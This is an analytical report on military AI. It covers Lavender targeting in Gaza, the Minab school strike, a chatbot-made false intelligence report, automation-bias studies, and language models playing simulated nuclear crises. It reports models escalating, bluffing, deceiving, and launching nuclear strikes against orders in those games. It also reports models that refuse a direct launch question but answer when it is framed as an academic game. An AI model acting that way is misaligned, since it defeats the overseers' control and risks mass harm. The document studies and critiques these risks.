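The journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender in the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine in April 2024, after interviewing six Israeli intelligence officers. They said developers had trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they resembled those members, using signs such as sharing a chat group with a militant or changing phones often. Commanders set the minimum score for a man to count as a target, and lowered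 it when they wanted more targets. At one point the resulting list held as many as 37,000 people.

The officers said they typically spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. At that rate, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats the officers' statements that they were a "rubber stamp" and that they estimated Lavender was wrong up to 10 per cent of the time. According to Abraham, the estimate came from a manual check of several hundred names about two weeks into the war, after which the army approved Lavender for general use.

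If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The officers said the mistakes included men who had the same name as a militant, men who used a phone that had once belonged to one, and police or civil defence workers whose communications resembled those of militants. Checking that the person was male would have caught a woman carrying a militant's old phone, but almost none of the other mistakes.

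The 10 per cent figure also leaves out most of the civilian harm, because it counts only people with no real link to an armed group and not the relatives and neighbours who died in the same strike. The officers said that in the first weeks the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and that they sometimes bombed a house when the target was out. Under those rules, even perfectly accurate software would have led to many civilian deaths.

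The Israeli military denied much of this, telling *The Guardian* that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently verify every target. It had earlier said that the Gospel gives a recommendation to an analyst, who makes a separate identification.

The military and the officers contradict each other about whether Lavender predicts who is a militant. They disagree less about whether it selects targets by itself, because the officers also said that a person approved each name, though they complained that the approval meant very little. The matching accounts of six officers who had used the system are fairly strong evidence that such cursory reviews took place, but they cannot show how common the reviews were or how long the practice lasted. The military could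 address those questions by publishing its sample checks and review times.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media put the death toll at 168 children and 14 adults. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) reported at least 175 deaths, most of them children.

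The weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out that only a few American allies have Tomahawks, and that neither Iran nor Israel does.

The mistake seems to have begun with an old database entry. People briefed on the early findings told CNN that Central Command had worked out the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) data that nobody had updated to show the school. The data listed the site as a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* reports that intelligence officers are supposed to check old DIA data against newer satellite imagery. It adds that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the agency, which concentrated on Iranian missiles and on China and North Korea.

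Software warnings gave the officers a chance to catch the mistake. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* describes alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform that prompted users to re-verify old intelligence. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* reports that senior commanders bypassed these warnings. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. According to a headline in The Decoder, the military also missed a note identifying the site as a school, which would mean someone in the system already had the right information.

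Nobody has publicly established what part Maven played in the strike on the school. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Maven was used in almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, so it was very probably used in this one. Maven might have identified the school as a target from new sensor data, or it might only have displayed an existing DIA record and helped staff match the target to a missile. The second seems more likely, because the known error was already in the record.

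Even then, if the transfer between systems dropped the warning about the record's age, the software made the danger harder to see. If the warning did appear on Maven's screens, people overrode it even though it was correct. Investigators have examined whether AI models or data-processing programs caused the error, but the Pentagon has not released their findings.

The official inquiry has moved slowly:

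| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Within a week of the strike | The first two stages of the damage assessment point to American responsibility |
| By 11 March | The Pentagon opens a formal investigation |
| April | The investigating officer submits a report to Central Command |
| 19 May | Central Command's head says the investigation is "coming to an end" |
| Early July | The report is still unpublished, and nobody has ordered the third stage of the damage assessment |
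| Late September | The report is still unpublished |

In the third stage, DIA analysts normally go through all the imagery and other intelligence on a strike. Cohen's sources called the absence of this stage unprecedented for a strike this prominent, and one of them said the Pentagon was "in damage control". A year earlier, a similar DIA review had contradicted President Trump's claim that American bombs had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. But an American official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the report needed more work because the failures went back years.

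Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has testified that what happened at the school "correlated" with an American attack, which falls short of accepting blame. Trump said in July that a mistake or old intelligence was possible, but he did not think there could be a conclusive report. By then, Associated Press (2026) had quoted an official who said the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been struck. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require.

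Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, the software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Staff also use more public information about civilian activity and have stricter procedures for updating planned targets.

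These changes address the right weakness, and public information would often be enough to identify a school. But Maven still cannot correct the military's main intelligence databases, so an outdated entry there will stay wrong until someone else corrects it. Commanders can presumably also bypass a new warning as easily as an old one.

### How much time a reviewer had

O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, cites former officials who suggest that people may simply be unable to keep up with AI-supported targeting. A rough calculation from the 1,000 targets of the war's first day shows what that pace would mean for the people checking them:

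24 hours × 3,600 seconds / 1,000 targets = 86.4 seconds per target

A single reviewer who never slept would have 86 seconds for each target. Ten reviewers working at all times, which would take about 30 people in eight-hour shifts, could divide the targets among them:

| Reviewers on duty at all times | Time per target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds |
| 10 | 14 minutes |
| 50 | 1 hour 12 minutes |
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes |

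This is a rough estimate because it assumes that all the checking happened on the day of the strikes, whereas planners can prepare buildings and bases as targets long before a war. If the same ten reviewers had spent 30 eight-hour days on the list beforehand, they would have had 2.4 hours for each target. Nobody has published the number of reviewers or the share of targets prepared in advance. The calculation fits the later days of a war better, since forces must then find new targets as they go. The Americans had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, or about 400 a day after the first day. At that rate, ten reviewers would have had 35 minutes for each target.

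Because Minab was a fixed site, analysts could have checked its record at any time in the years before the war. A reviewer might also have caught the error in fourteen minutes by looking at a recent satellite image. Spending two hours comparing the coordinates with the DIA entry would only have confirmed that they matched. The source a reviewer checks the target against can therefore matter as much as the time available.

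Commanders were still under time pressure. If half of the 1,000 targets had carried a warning about old data, and each warning had taken an hour to check, ten analysts working around the clock would have needed 50 hours. Commanders who hoped to surprise Iran may have thought that delay too long, though it seems modest next to the deaths of more than 150 people. Warnings on a large share of the list would also have been easy to dismiss as routine.

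### The Chinese ship

The third case involved a written intelligence report. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story of 18 September, revealed that the report had circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. American forces prepared to intercept the ship.

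Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, gives the sequence:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asks an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, its list of cargo.
2. The chatbot combines public information with secret intercepted signals and wrongly identifies the cargo.
3. The analyst uses AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report.
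4. The report circulates, and the military sends up aircraft and prepares an armed boarding party.
5. Officials look more closely at the underlying intelligence, find the error and call off the operation.

The third step may have done as much damage as the second. Readers have some reason to trust a conventional intelligence report because a trained person has usually weighed its sources. A language model can produce the same format without that work. Readers of the finished report would have found it hard to tell that its central claim came from a chatbot.

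Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs wargaming research at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who did not question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident while knowing less about the sources.

Keating calls the episode a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible, but no public account describes what the analyst checked, so it is unclear whether the analyst misunderstood the intercepts or never opened them, which would be different mistakes. No one has explained why officials took a second look, either. If a routine check before every boarding caught the error, the safeguards worked, though late, but the military may just have been lucky that one sceptical officer asked a question.

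CNN had four anonymous sources, two of whom described the preparations for boarding. It could not determine what the ship was carrying. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) reports that CNN also could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. If it was a commercial product, giving it secret intercepts would have been a security breach as well as an analytical failure. The Pentagon and the Pacific branch of Special Operations Command did not answer CNN's questions. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Central Command did not immediately respond either. No official appears to have confirmed or denied the story since.

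Within days, three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked Defense Secretary Hegseth and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate the ship and the Minab strike. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the senators relied on public reports and did not independently establish either failure. No inspector general appears to have published findings in response.

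One of CNN's sources was probably exaggerating in saying that the report "almost started a war". In 1993 the United States said that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships and aircraft followed it for weeks, until an inspection in a Saudi port found no such chemicals. China was furious and demanded an apology, which it did not get, but there was no fighting. An armed boarding at sea in the middle of a war would have been riskier, especially if the crew had resisted. It might well have caused a serious crisis, but both governments would have had several chances to avoid war.

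### Bad intelligence before AI

The *Yinhe* affair also shows that American intelligence could be wrong about a Chinese ship's cargo without using a chatbot. A closer precedent for Minab is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, which killed three people. CIA officers had meant to propose a Yugoslav arms agency as the target, but used an unsuitable method to find its address on a map. The military's databases should have exposed the mistake, but nobody had updated them after the embassy moved. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that one intelligence officer had doubted the location and telephoned colleagues, but had not managed to stop the strike. The arms agency was the only target the CIA nominated in the campaign, so the volume of work cannot explain the error.

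Retired Lieutenant General Shanahan, who led Project Maven before he ran the Pentagon's AI centre, largely blames people for Minab. The Decoder quotes him as saying that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a dying career field that had declined over two decades of counterterrorism, and said that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

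Software can search thousands of records for stale data much more reliably than tired analysts can. The best evidence is the warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed before the Minab strike. The correct information was in the computers, as it was on the *Vincennes* in 1988. In the case of the ship, though, the software had made the error look more credible, and people found it by going back to the original intelligence.

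Defenders of these systems are right that AI did not create the problem of bad intelligence, but their argument does not account for scale. Suppose that one target in every 1,000 is a school or hospital that a database lists as a military site. A headquarters that processes 55 targets a day, as the 18th Airborne Corps did in one operation, would make such a mistake about every 18 days. At 1,000 targets a day, it would make one every day. If software speeds up targeting tenfold, the error rate must fall to a tenth to keep the number of mistakes per day the same. A faster campaign might end sooner and so involve fewer targets in total, but the war with Iran was still going on in November.

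There is little sign so far of an improvement that large. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, examined early American use of military AI in Somalia. It found that civilian harm rose after AI was introduced, and it found no evidence that AI had reduced that harm. The software may not have caused the increase, because the Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017 and the number of strikes rose sharply. But the finding is evidence against the claim that better detection protects civilians whatever rules commanders follow.

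The Pentagon has also cut the staff and tools that would help it measure such harm. The Intercept (2026) quotes a report in which officials from the Joint Staff and the regional commands said the cuts made it harder to prevent civilian harm or respond to it. The missing tools included a data platform for tracking incidents. Some relevant evidence may be secret. On 10 February 2026, 18 days before the Minab strike, the DoD Inspector General issued a fully classified evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had integrated Maven.

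## Experiments on human reliance and on language models in simulated crises

The cases from Gaza, Minab and the Chinese ship do not show how much the machines contributed, because nobody can rerun a day of war with a human adviser in place of the software. Experimenters can make that comparison. Psychologists have given people deliberately wrong automated advice since the 1990s. More recently, researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries in simulated crises to see what they would do.

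### Pilots and the public

The early studies used flight simulators. In 1998 Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues reported on 25 airline pilots who flew with automation that sometimes failed. When it failed without a warning, the pilots missed the problem about 55 per cent of the time, which psychologists call an error of omission. When it falsely reported an engine fire, nearly all of them shut the engine down although the other instruments looked normal, which is an error of commission. Two thirds later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not existed, much as the crew of the *Vincennes* remembered a descent. The more experienced pilots missed more problems.

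A year later the same psychologists tested students on a simpler flying task. Students with only gauges caught 97 per cent of the events that mattered, while those who also had an automated monitor caught 59 per cent of the events it failed to report.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, took the question to a military task and a much larger sample, about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to say whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile:

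1. They practise on five aircraft with no time limit and learn each time whether they were right.
2. In ten test rounds they have 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft with some features hidden.
3. A "team member" then suggests an answer. The instructions describe it as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in training. Its advice is right or wrong at random, and in some rounds no advice arrives.
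4. Participants who received advice keep their answer or change it.

They changed it 23 per cent of the time. Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most, because beginners often overestimate what they understand. Their estimates of how often people changed their answers after AI advice fit that prediction:

| Measure of AI background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
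|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The curve is real but modest, and its right-hand end is uncertain because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. It also measures reliance rather than error, since it counts switches to right and wrong answers alike. Participants had correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

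Horowitz and Kahn defended the use of a public sample by arguing that fairly junior personnel would do this work and that nothing suggested they would do it differently than the public. Their later test on future officers cast doubt on that assumption.

### Cadets and serving officers

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were of similar age and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer, wrong AI advice changed the answer in 3.9 per cent of the cadets' trials and 9 per cent of the comparison group's.

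Those percentages probably understate the problem, because the totals seem to include trials in which the advice was correct. The paper's statistical model, which covers only trials with wrong advice, gives rates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. Even these rates include people who had already chosen the wrong answer, so the advice gave them no reason to change it. During practice, the cadets had identified 77 per cent of the aircraft and the public 52 per cent. If they did as well in the test, wrong advice misled about one in nine of the cadets who had first answered correctly, and about one in three of the members of the public who had done so.

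The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and concludes that algorithm aversion, the tendency to dismiss a machine's good advice, is far more common than automation bias. That figure seems too high. If half of the trials carried correct advice, the cadets must have rejected about nine tenths of it, although most would have agreed with it from the start. The count probably includes people who kept an answer that already matched the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer.

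The cadets' response to the description of the adviser is better evidence of good judgement. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when it was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in training, while the public made almost no distinction. Military training may explain this, but the cadets also took the test in 2025, three years after the public, and knew more about AI. They were volunteers from one course, and the design could not detect errors of omission, which had been so common in the cockpit.

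The results of an experiment with a more realistic system differ from the reports of rubber-stamping in Gaza. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of a real targeting system. According to the abstract, reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, it found strong algorithm aversion rather than the automation bias many had feared. The aversion was strongest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Adding explanations reduced the aversion and led people to weigh the system's recommendations more thoughtfully.

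Both this result and the Gaza accounts could be true. Someone who considers a few strikes in an experiment has no queue of names waiting and no commander asking for more targets, so personal scepticism may affect the answer. Kahn and colleagues argue that if standard procedures require soldiers to trust a system more than it deserves, the fault lies with the organisation, and testing individuals will not reveal it.

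Senior officers also say they are selective about trusting AI. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who rated their trust in hypothetical military AI systems with randomly varied features. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust rose from 0.59 for a moderately precise system to 0.70 for the most precise. Officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more when it left people some control and followed international rules. These attitudes are sensible, but an officer who sincerely holds them can still approve whatever a system recommends when tired.

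### Models as leaders and as stand-ins for experts

The first experiments on the models themselves tested what they would do if no human intervened. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had one model at a time play the leaders of eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every leader chose from 27 actions, from messages and trade talks to a full nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios (a calm start, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

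They scored actions by severity, from −2 for de-escalation through 12 for non-violent escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. One nuclear attack therefore outweighs 29 de-escalatory actions, and a model that acts peacefully on most days can still receive a high score.

All five models escalated, even from the calm start, often in sudden jumps that were hard to predict. Peaceful actions were still more common, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out, but most of the models took violent or nuclear actions in rare cases. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes chatbots helpful and cautious. Its explanation for one nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it", and another of its explanations reproduced the opening text of *Star Wars*.

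That study had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have behaved better. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared people with language models. They had 214 national security experts play a two-move war game about a crisis between the United States and China, then had language models simulate the same teams. Players could choose any of 21 actions.

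Models and experts agreed on about half of the actions. On the rest they differed systematically, in ways that depended on which model was used. The number and aggressiveness of the actions also depended on whether the researchers had the model write out a discussion among the players or simply state the team's decision. The simulated discussions contained little real exchange between players. Telling the model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths hardly affected the outcome, though such traits would surely have affected a human team. The results are mixed on whether models are more aggressive than people, although later papers sometimes cite them as proof that models are. They are stronger evidence that a model is a poor substitute for a group of experts who disagree.

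Rongwu Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models in *Nuclear Deployed* (2025). According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control*, the models took catastrophic actions and deceived people without being told to, and in some runs they launched nuclear strikes against orders. Models with stronger reasoning were no safer.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who works on strategy at King's College London, set up a longer contest between three leading models of the time: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The models led two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

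On every turn, each model assessed the situation and its opponent and predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced an intended move and privately chose its actual one. Both sides moved at once. They chose from a ladder of 30 options: eight concessions, a return to the starting positions, 11 steps from diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war, and ten nuclear steps. Each option had a score, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war, but the models saw only the descriptions. Any nuclear move had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that raised it by one to three steps, and only the side responsible knew that this was unintended.

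Each model played 14 sides in all, counting both sides when it played itself. This is how often it reached the main nuclear thresholds:

| Model | 450 or above (tactical use) | 850 or above (strategic threat) | 1,000 (strategic war) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's strategic wars were accidents. It had chosen options worth 950 and 725, and the accident rule raised them to 1,000. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. No model chose any of the eight concessions. Threats mostly failed, and opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of moves at the nuclear level.

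Reports of the study often quote a figure of 95 per cent, but they use it to describe different things. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) and *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) both use it for threats. The paper reports that the two sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of games, and it gives the same figure for games with tactical nuclear use.

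The figure for use may be too high because the ladder scores a tactical strike at 450 but a threat to destroy cities at 850, although nothing explodes. If Payne counted every move of 450 or more as use, some of those games contained only threats. He mentions three occasions when a model made such a threat and no one had used a nuclear weapon. If these were three separate games that went no further, models still used nuclear weapons in 17 of the 21 games, or 81 per cent.

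Deadlines seemed to matter most for GPT-5.2. It reached the tactical threshold on one of the six sides it played in games without a deadline, and on all eight in games with one. Against other models, it won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight with one. However, the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, including threats of a first strike and of regime change, so the results don't show how much of the difference was due to the deadlines.

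The models also produced about 780,000 words explaining their moves. Claude did roughly what it had announced in 84 per cent of its low-level moves, but went further than announced in 60 to 70 per cent of its higher-level ones. In one game it wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks" of escalation and threatened a strategic strike on the same turn. GPT-5.2 described a volley of nuclear strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". Gemini called its unpredictability "a tool, not just a trait".

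Payne's conclusion that the models spontaneously attempt deception and reason about their opponents' minds goes too far, because the game asked them on every turn to judge the opponent's honesty, predict its move, and state an intention separately from an action. The written profile of one of the two leaders also called him unpredictable, cunning and dramatic, so some of Gemini's bravado came from the role it was given. Payne fairly replies that each model kept its own style whichever leader it played. The games do show that models can bluff skilfully when the format encourages it. As Payne admits, it is harder to establish whether the models' written reasons caused their moves.

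### How much the rules explain

The games rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that had chosen the higher rung on the escalation ladder generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear strikes weakened the armies, but the side that ordered them could still win. A model that offered a concession would usually have lost territory, which makes the absence of concessions weaker evidence that the models were averse to compromise.

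The instructions pushed in the same direction. In the scenario where Gemini chose all-out war, the prompt read "The side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate" and said that failing to act would mean certain destruction. Another prompt told the leaders that they would lose their allies if they backed down. Yet GPT-5.2 played 40 turns against itself in the alliance scenario without going beyond nuclear signalling, so the rules alone did not determine the outcome. The differences between models under identical rules are probably the most reliable part of the results.

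Other experiments confirm that a prompt's wording strongly affects how much models escalate. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple, non-technical changes substantially reduced escalation in an earlier study's war game. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on a dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more after a prompt that stressed coercion, and a prompt that stressed norms sharply reduced escalation. The study counted harsh rhetoric and economic pressure as escalation, so it provides little evidence about nuclear use. The differences it found are very unlikely to be due to chance, but with enough rounds even a small shift would be statistically significant.

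The language of the prompt can also affect what a model recommends. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? Try Asking It in Japanese* (2026) put nine models in a contest over an imaginary resource and varied only the language used in the decisive round. Only one of the two countries had nuclear weapons, and launching them won the game, so the rules again favoured a strike. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch, but all nine played when the question was presented as a move in an academic game. A refusal in an ordinary conversation is therefore poor evidence of what a model will do inside planning software that presents the same choice as an exercise.

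These newer experiments extend Payne's work without replicating it. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) also covers proliferation and arms control, which the crisis games left out. Payne says that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and few pairs of models met more than once in the same scenario. GPT-5.2 and Gemini apparently played the first-strike and regime-survival scenarios twice each, and each model won one game in each scenario, so one result does not reliably predict the next. Aryan Shrivastava, Jessica Hullman and Max Lamparth tested consistency more directly in 2024 by repeatedly asking models the same crisis questions. The written answers differed in substance, even when the researchers reduced the randomness of the models' output.

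Another objection is that the models were trained on many thrillers and Cold War strategy books, in which crises tend to escalate because the story depends on it. The *Star Wars* text is an unusually clear sign of this, though it came from a raw model, and newer chatbots would be unlikely to produce anything so obvious. Payne thinks strategic writing that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable may have influenced his models. Nobody has isolated the effect of such texts. Even if they do explain the escalation, the result is not harmless, because a model advising a real headquarters would have been trained on the same texts.

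Nothing real was at stake in any of these games, and Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Human players also know that a war game isn't real. Proud Prophet, a 1983 Pentagon exercise with senior officials, also ended in a nuclear exchange, according to Paul Bracken's *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012). Payne compares his models with the behaviour of real leaders since 1945, but he should compare them with people playing his game under his rules. Lamparth and colleagues made that kind of comparison and found a much smaller gap between models and people than the headlines about Payne's study suggest.

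### From moves in a game to advice

Payne accepts the most common objection, that no state proposes to let a language model decide on nuclear war. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but he added that human strategists already use models for advice, which shapes their discussions. According to Talbert's *The Triage Trap* (2026), the software exerts this influence by determining which options reach a commander before the commander begins to weigh them.

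This is a good reason to study the models, but it changes which results matter. The counts of nuclear strikes, the win rates and the launches against orders all come from games in which nobody could overrule the model, so they are direct evidence only about autonomous decisions. A person who receives the model's choice as a recommendation can refuse it, and the Israeli experiment suggests that many would hesitate, at least when the likely harm is large and visible.

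The effects of wording are more relevant to advice. Staff in a crisis would write their questions in a hurry, mention the deadline and perhaps describe the enemy as about to strike, and GPT-5.2 became most aggressive under those conditions. Two allied headquarters could ask about the same crisis in different languages and receive different recommendations. If models also avoid concessions in games that don't punish concessions, the options they give a commander might never include a compromise. The flat discussions that Lamparth and colleagues observed are instead a problem for exercises in which staff have a model play the enemy or a group of advisers.

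The experiments on people are directly relevant to automated advice, but they involve an easier problem than a national leader would face. A leader can't check whether an opponent is bluffing the way a cadet can check the shape of an aircraft's wing. The cockpit studies come closest to testing the danger of an incomplete summary, and the pilots and students in them were bad at noticing what the automation did not report.

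None of these experiments gave officers a model's options in a simulated crisis and recorded what they then decided. A simple experiment of this kind would give two groups the same crisis and the same list of options, but leave the most promising compromise off one group's list. The share of that group who thought of the compromise anyway would directly measure how far the model's list had limited their judgement.

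## AI in the rebuilding of nuclear command, 2018–2026

While researchers tested language models in simulated crises, the United States was replacing the equipment of its nuclear command system. Much of the old equipment cannot run modern AI, so officials are deciding where to allow AI while engineers design the replacements.

### Old equipment and new threats

The president still relies on nuclear communications "built on Cold War-era architecture", according to *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces* (Davis, 2026), the Senate testimony of the general who commands the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles. Until 2019, one network that carried orders to nuclear forces stored data on eight-inch floppy disks. The Air Force has only four aircraft from which leaders would direct a war if an attack destroyed command centres on the ground, and it is taking spare parts from a retired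 NASA 747 to keep them flying.

The threats have also changed. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study by a former Pentagon space adviser, points to Chinese and Russian weapons that can attack satellites, and to hypersonic missiles that manoeuvre on the way to their targets. Designers in the 1960s planned for neither. Digital equipment can send more data over more routes than the old analogue systems, but it also gives hackers more ways in.

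The Congressional Budget Office estimated that operating and modernising all American nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over ten years (cited in Congressional Research Service, 2025). It attributed about $79 billion of that, or 8 per cent, to modernising command, communications and early warning. No published figure shows how much will be spent on AI. The Air Force is buying new command aircraft, new radio receivers, a digital network that does not depend on satellites, and software that combines several old planning programs.

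In 2018 the defense secretary put the head of Strategic Command in charge of all of NC3. The armed services still buy and run most of the equipment, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*. Hays thinks too many organisations share the responsibility. As a result, each service could add AI software that seems harmless by itself while nobody examines the combined effect. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) describes a workshop at which 30 specialists and officials knew of no agreed American process for judging proposals to add such software.

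### What officials have adopted and ruled out

How much AI is already in nuclear command depends on how AI is defined. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) defines it to include programs that recognise missile launches by following rules written by engineers. By that standard, AI has been part of early warning for decades. Machine learning is more recent. The 2025 workshop could not establish whether officials were considering language models at all.

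Public statements support roughly this division:

| Status | Uses |
|---|---|
| In service | Rule-based launch detection; merging data from many sensors; machine learning to detect network intrusions |
| In development | Decision-support tools for Strategic Command |
| Proposed | Choosing routes for messages; predicting equipment failures; revising plans and assessing damage during a war |
| Ruled out | Letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons |

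The official language has changed faster than the equipment. Mishra and Reiner note that the US government's 2018 nuclear policy review did not mention AI and referred only to new technologies for displaying and analysing information. By 2025 Strategic Command was telling Congress that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". But Hays finds no explicit American decision to put AI into the most critical parts of the system.

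Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024) that AI could reduce the risk of nuclear war if governments used it carefully. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), they judged that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They mentioned cybersecurity as one area of nuclear command where work on AI was continuing.

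The ban on machine decisions has wide support among officers. General Anthony Cotton, who then led Strategic Command, said his headquarters would never have a machine like the one in the film *WarGames*, which nearly starts a nuclear war. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, also wants human leaders to keep making such decisions. Most of the uses of AI under discussion would affect what those leaders know and which choices they see.

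### Warning and data fusion

An infrared satellite has to distinguish rocket exhaust from sunlight, fires and other bright sources. A machine-learning classifier would learn the difference from recorded examples instead of following fixed rules. It might have recognised the sunlit clouds that caused Petrov's false alarm in 1983 if its training data had included similar scenes. Hays reports that developers are exploring AI to separate real threats from space debris and reflected sunlight.

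A mistake at this stage would reach the president within minutes. In Blair's timeline, warning teams report their confidence four minutes after a launch, and officers may call the White House based on that report. The officers could telephone the sensor sites to check, as they did in 1979, but if the sites used the same classifier, they would probably repeat its mistake.

The wording on the screen matters too. Scharre and Depp imagine software that detects a missile being fuelled. It could report "fueling", which is what it detected, or "preparing to launch", which is a guess about the enemy's intentions. An analyst who reads "fueling" has a reason to look for more evidence.

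Data fusion combines readings from different sensors after detection. Mishra and Reiner describe Pathfinder, software that NORAD uses to fuse data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. The data used to sit in separate systems, so nobody could see it all together. Fusion can reveal that two faint signals come from one object, but the merged data may no longer show which sensor supplied which part. Officers dismissed the false attack warning of June 1980 because some sensor data reached them without passing through the faulty computer. If a fusion system replaced such direct feeds, officers would lose that check.

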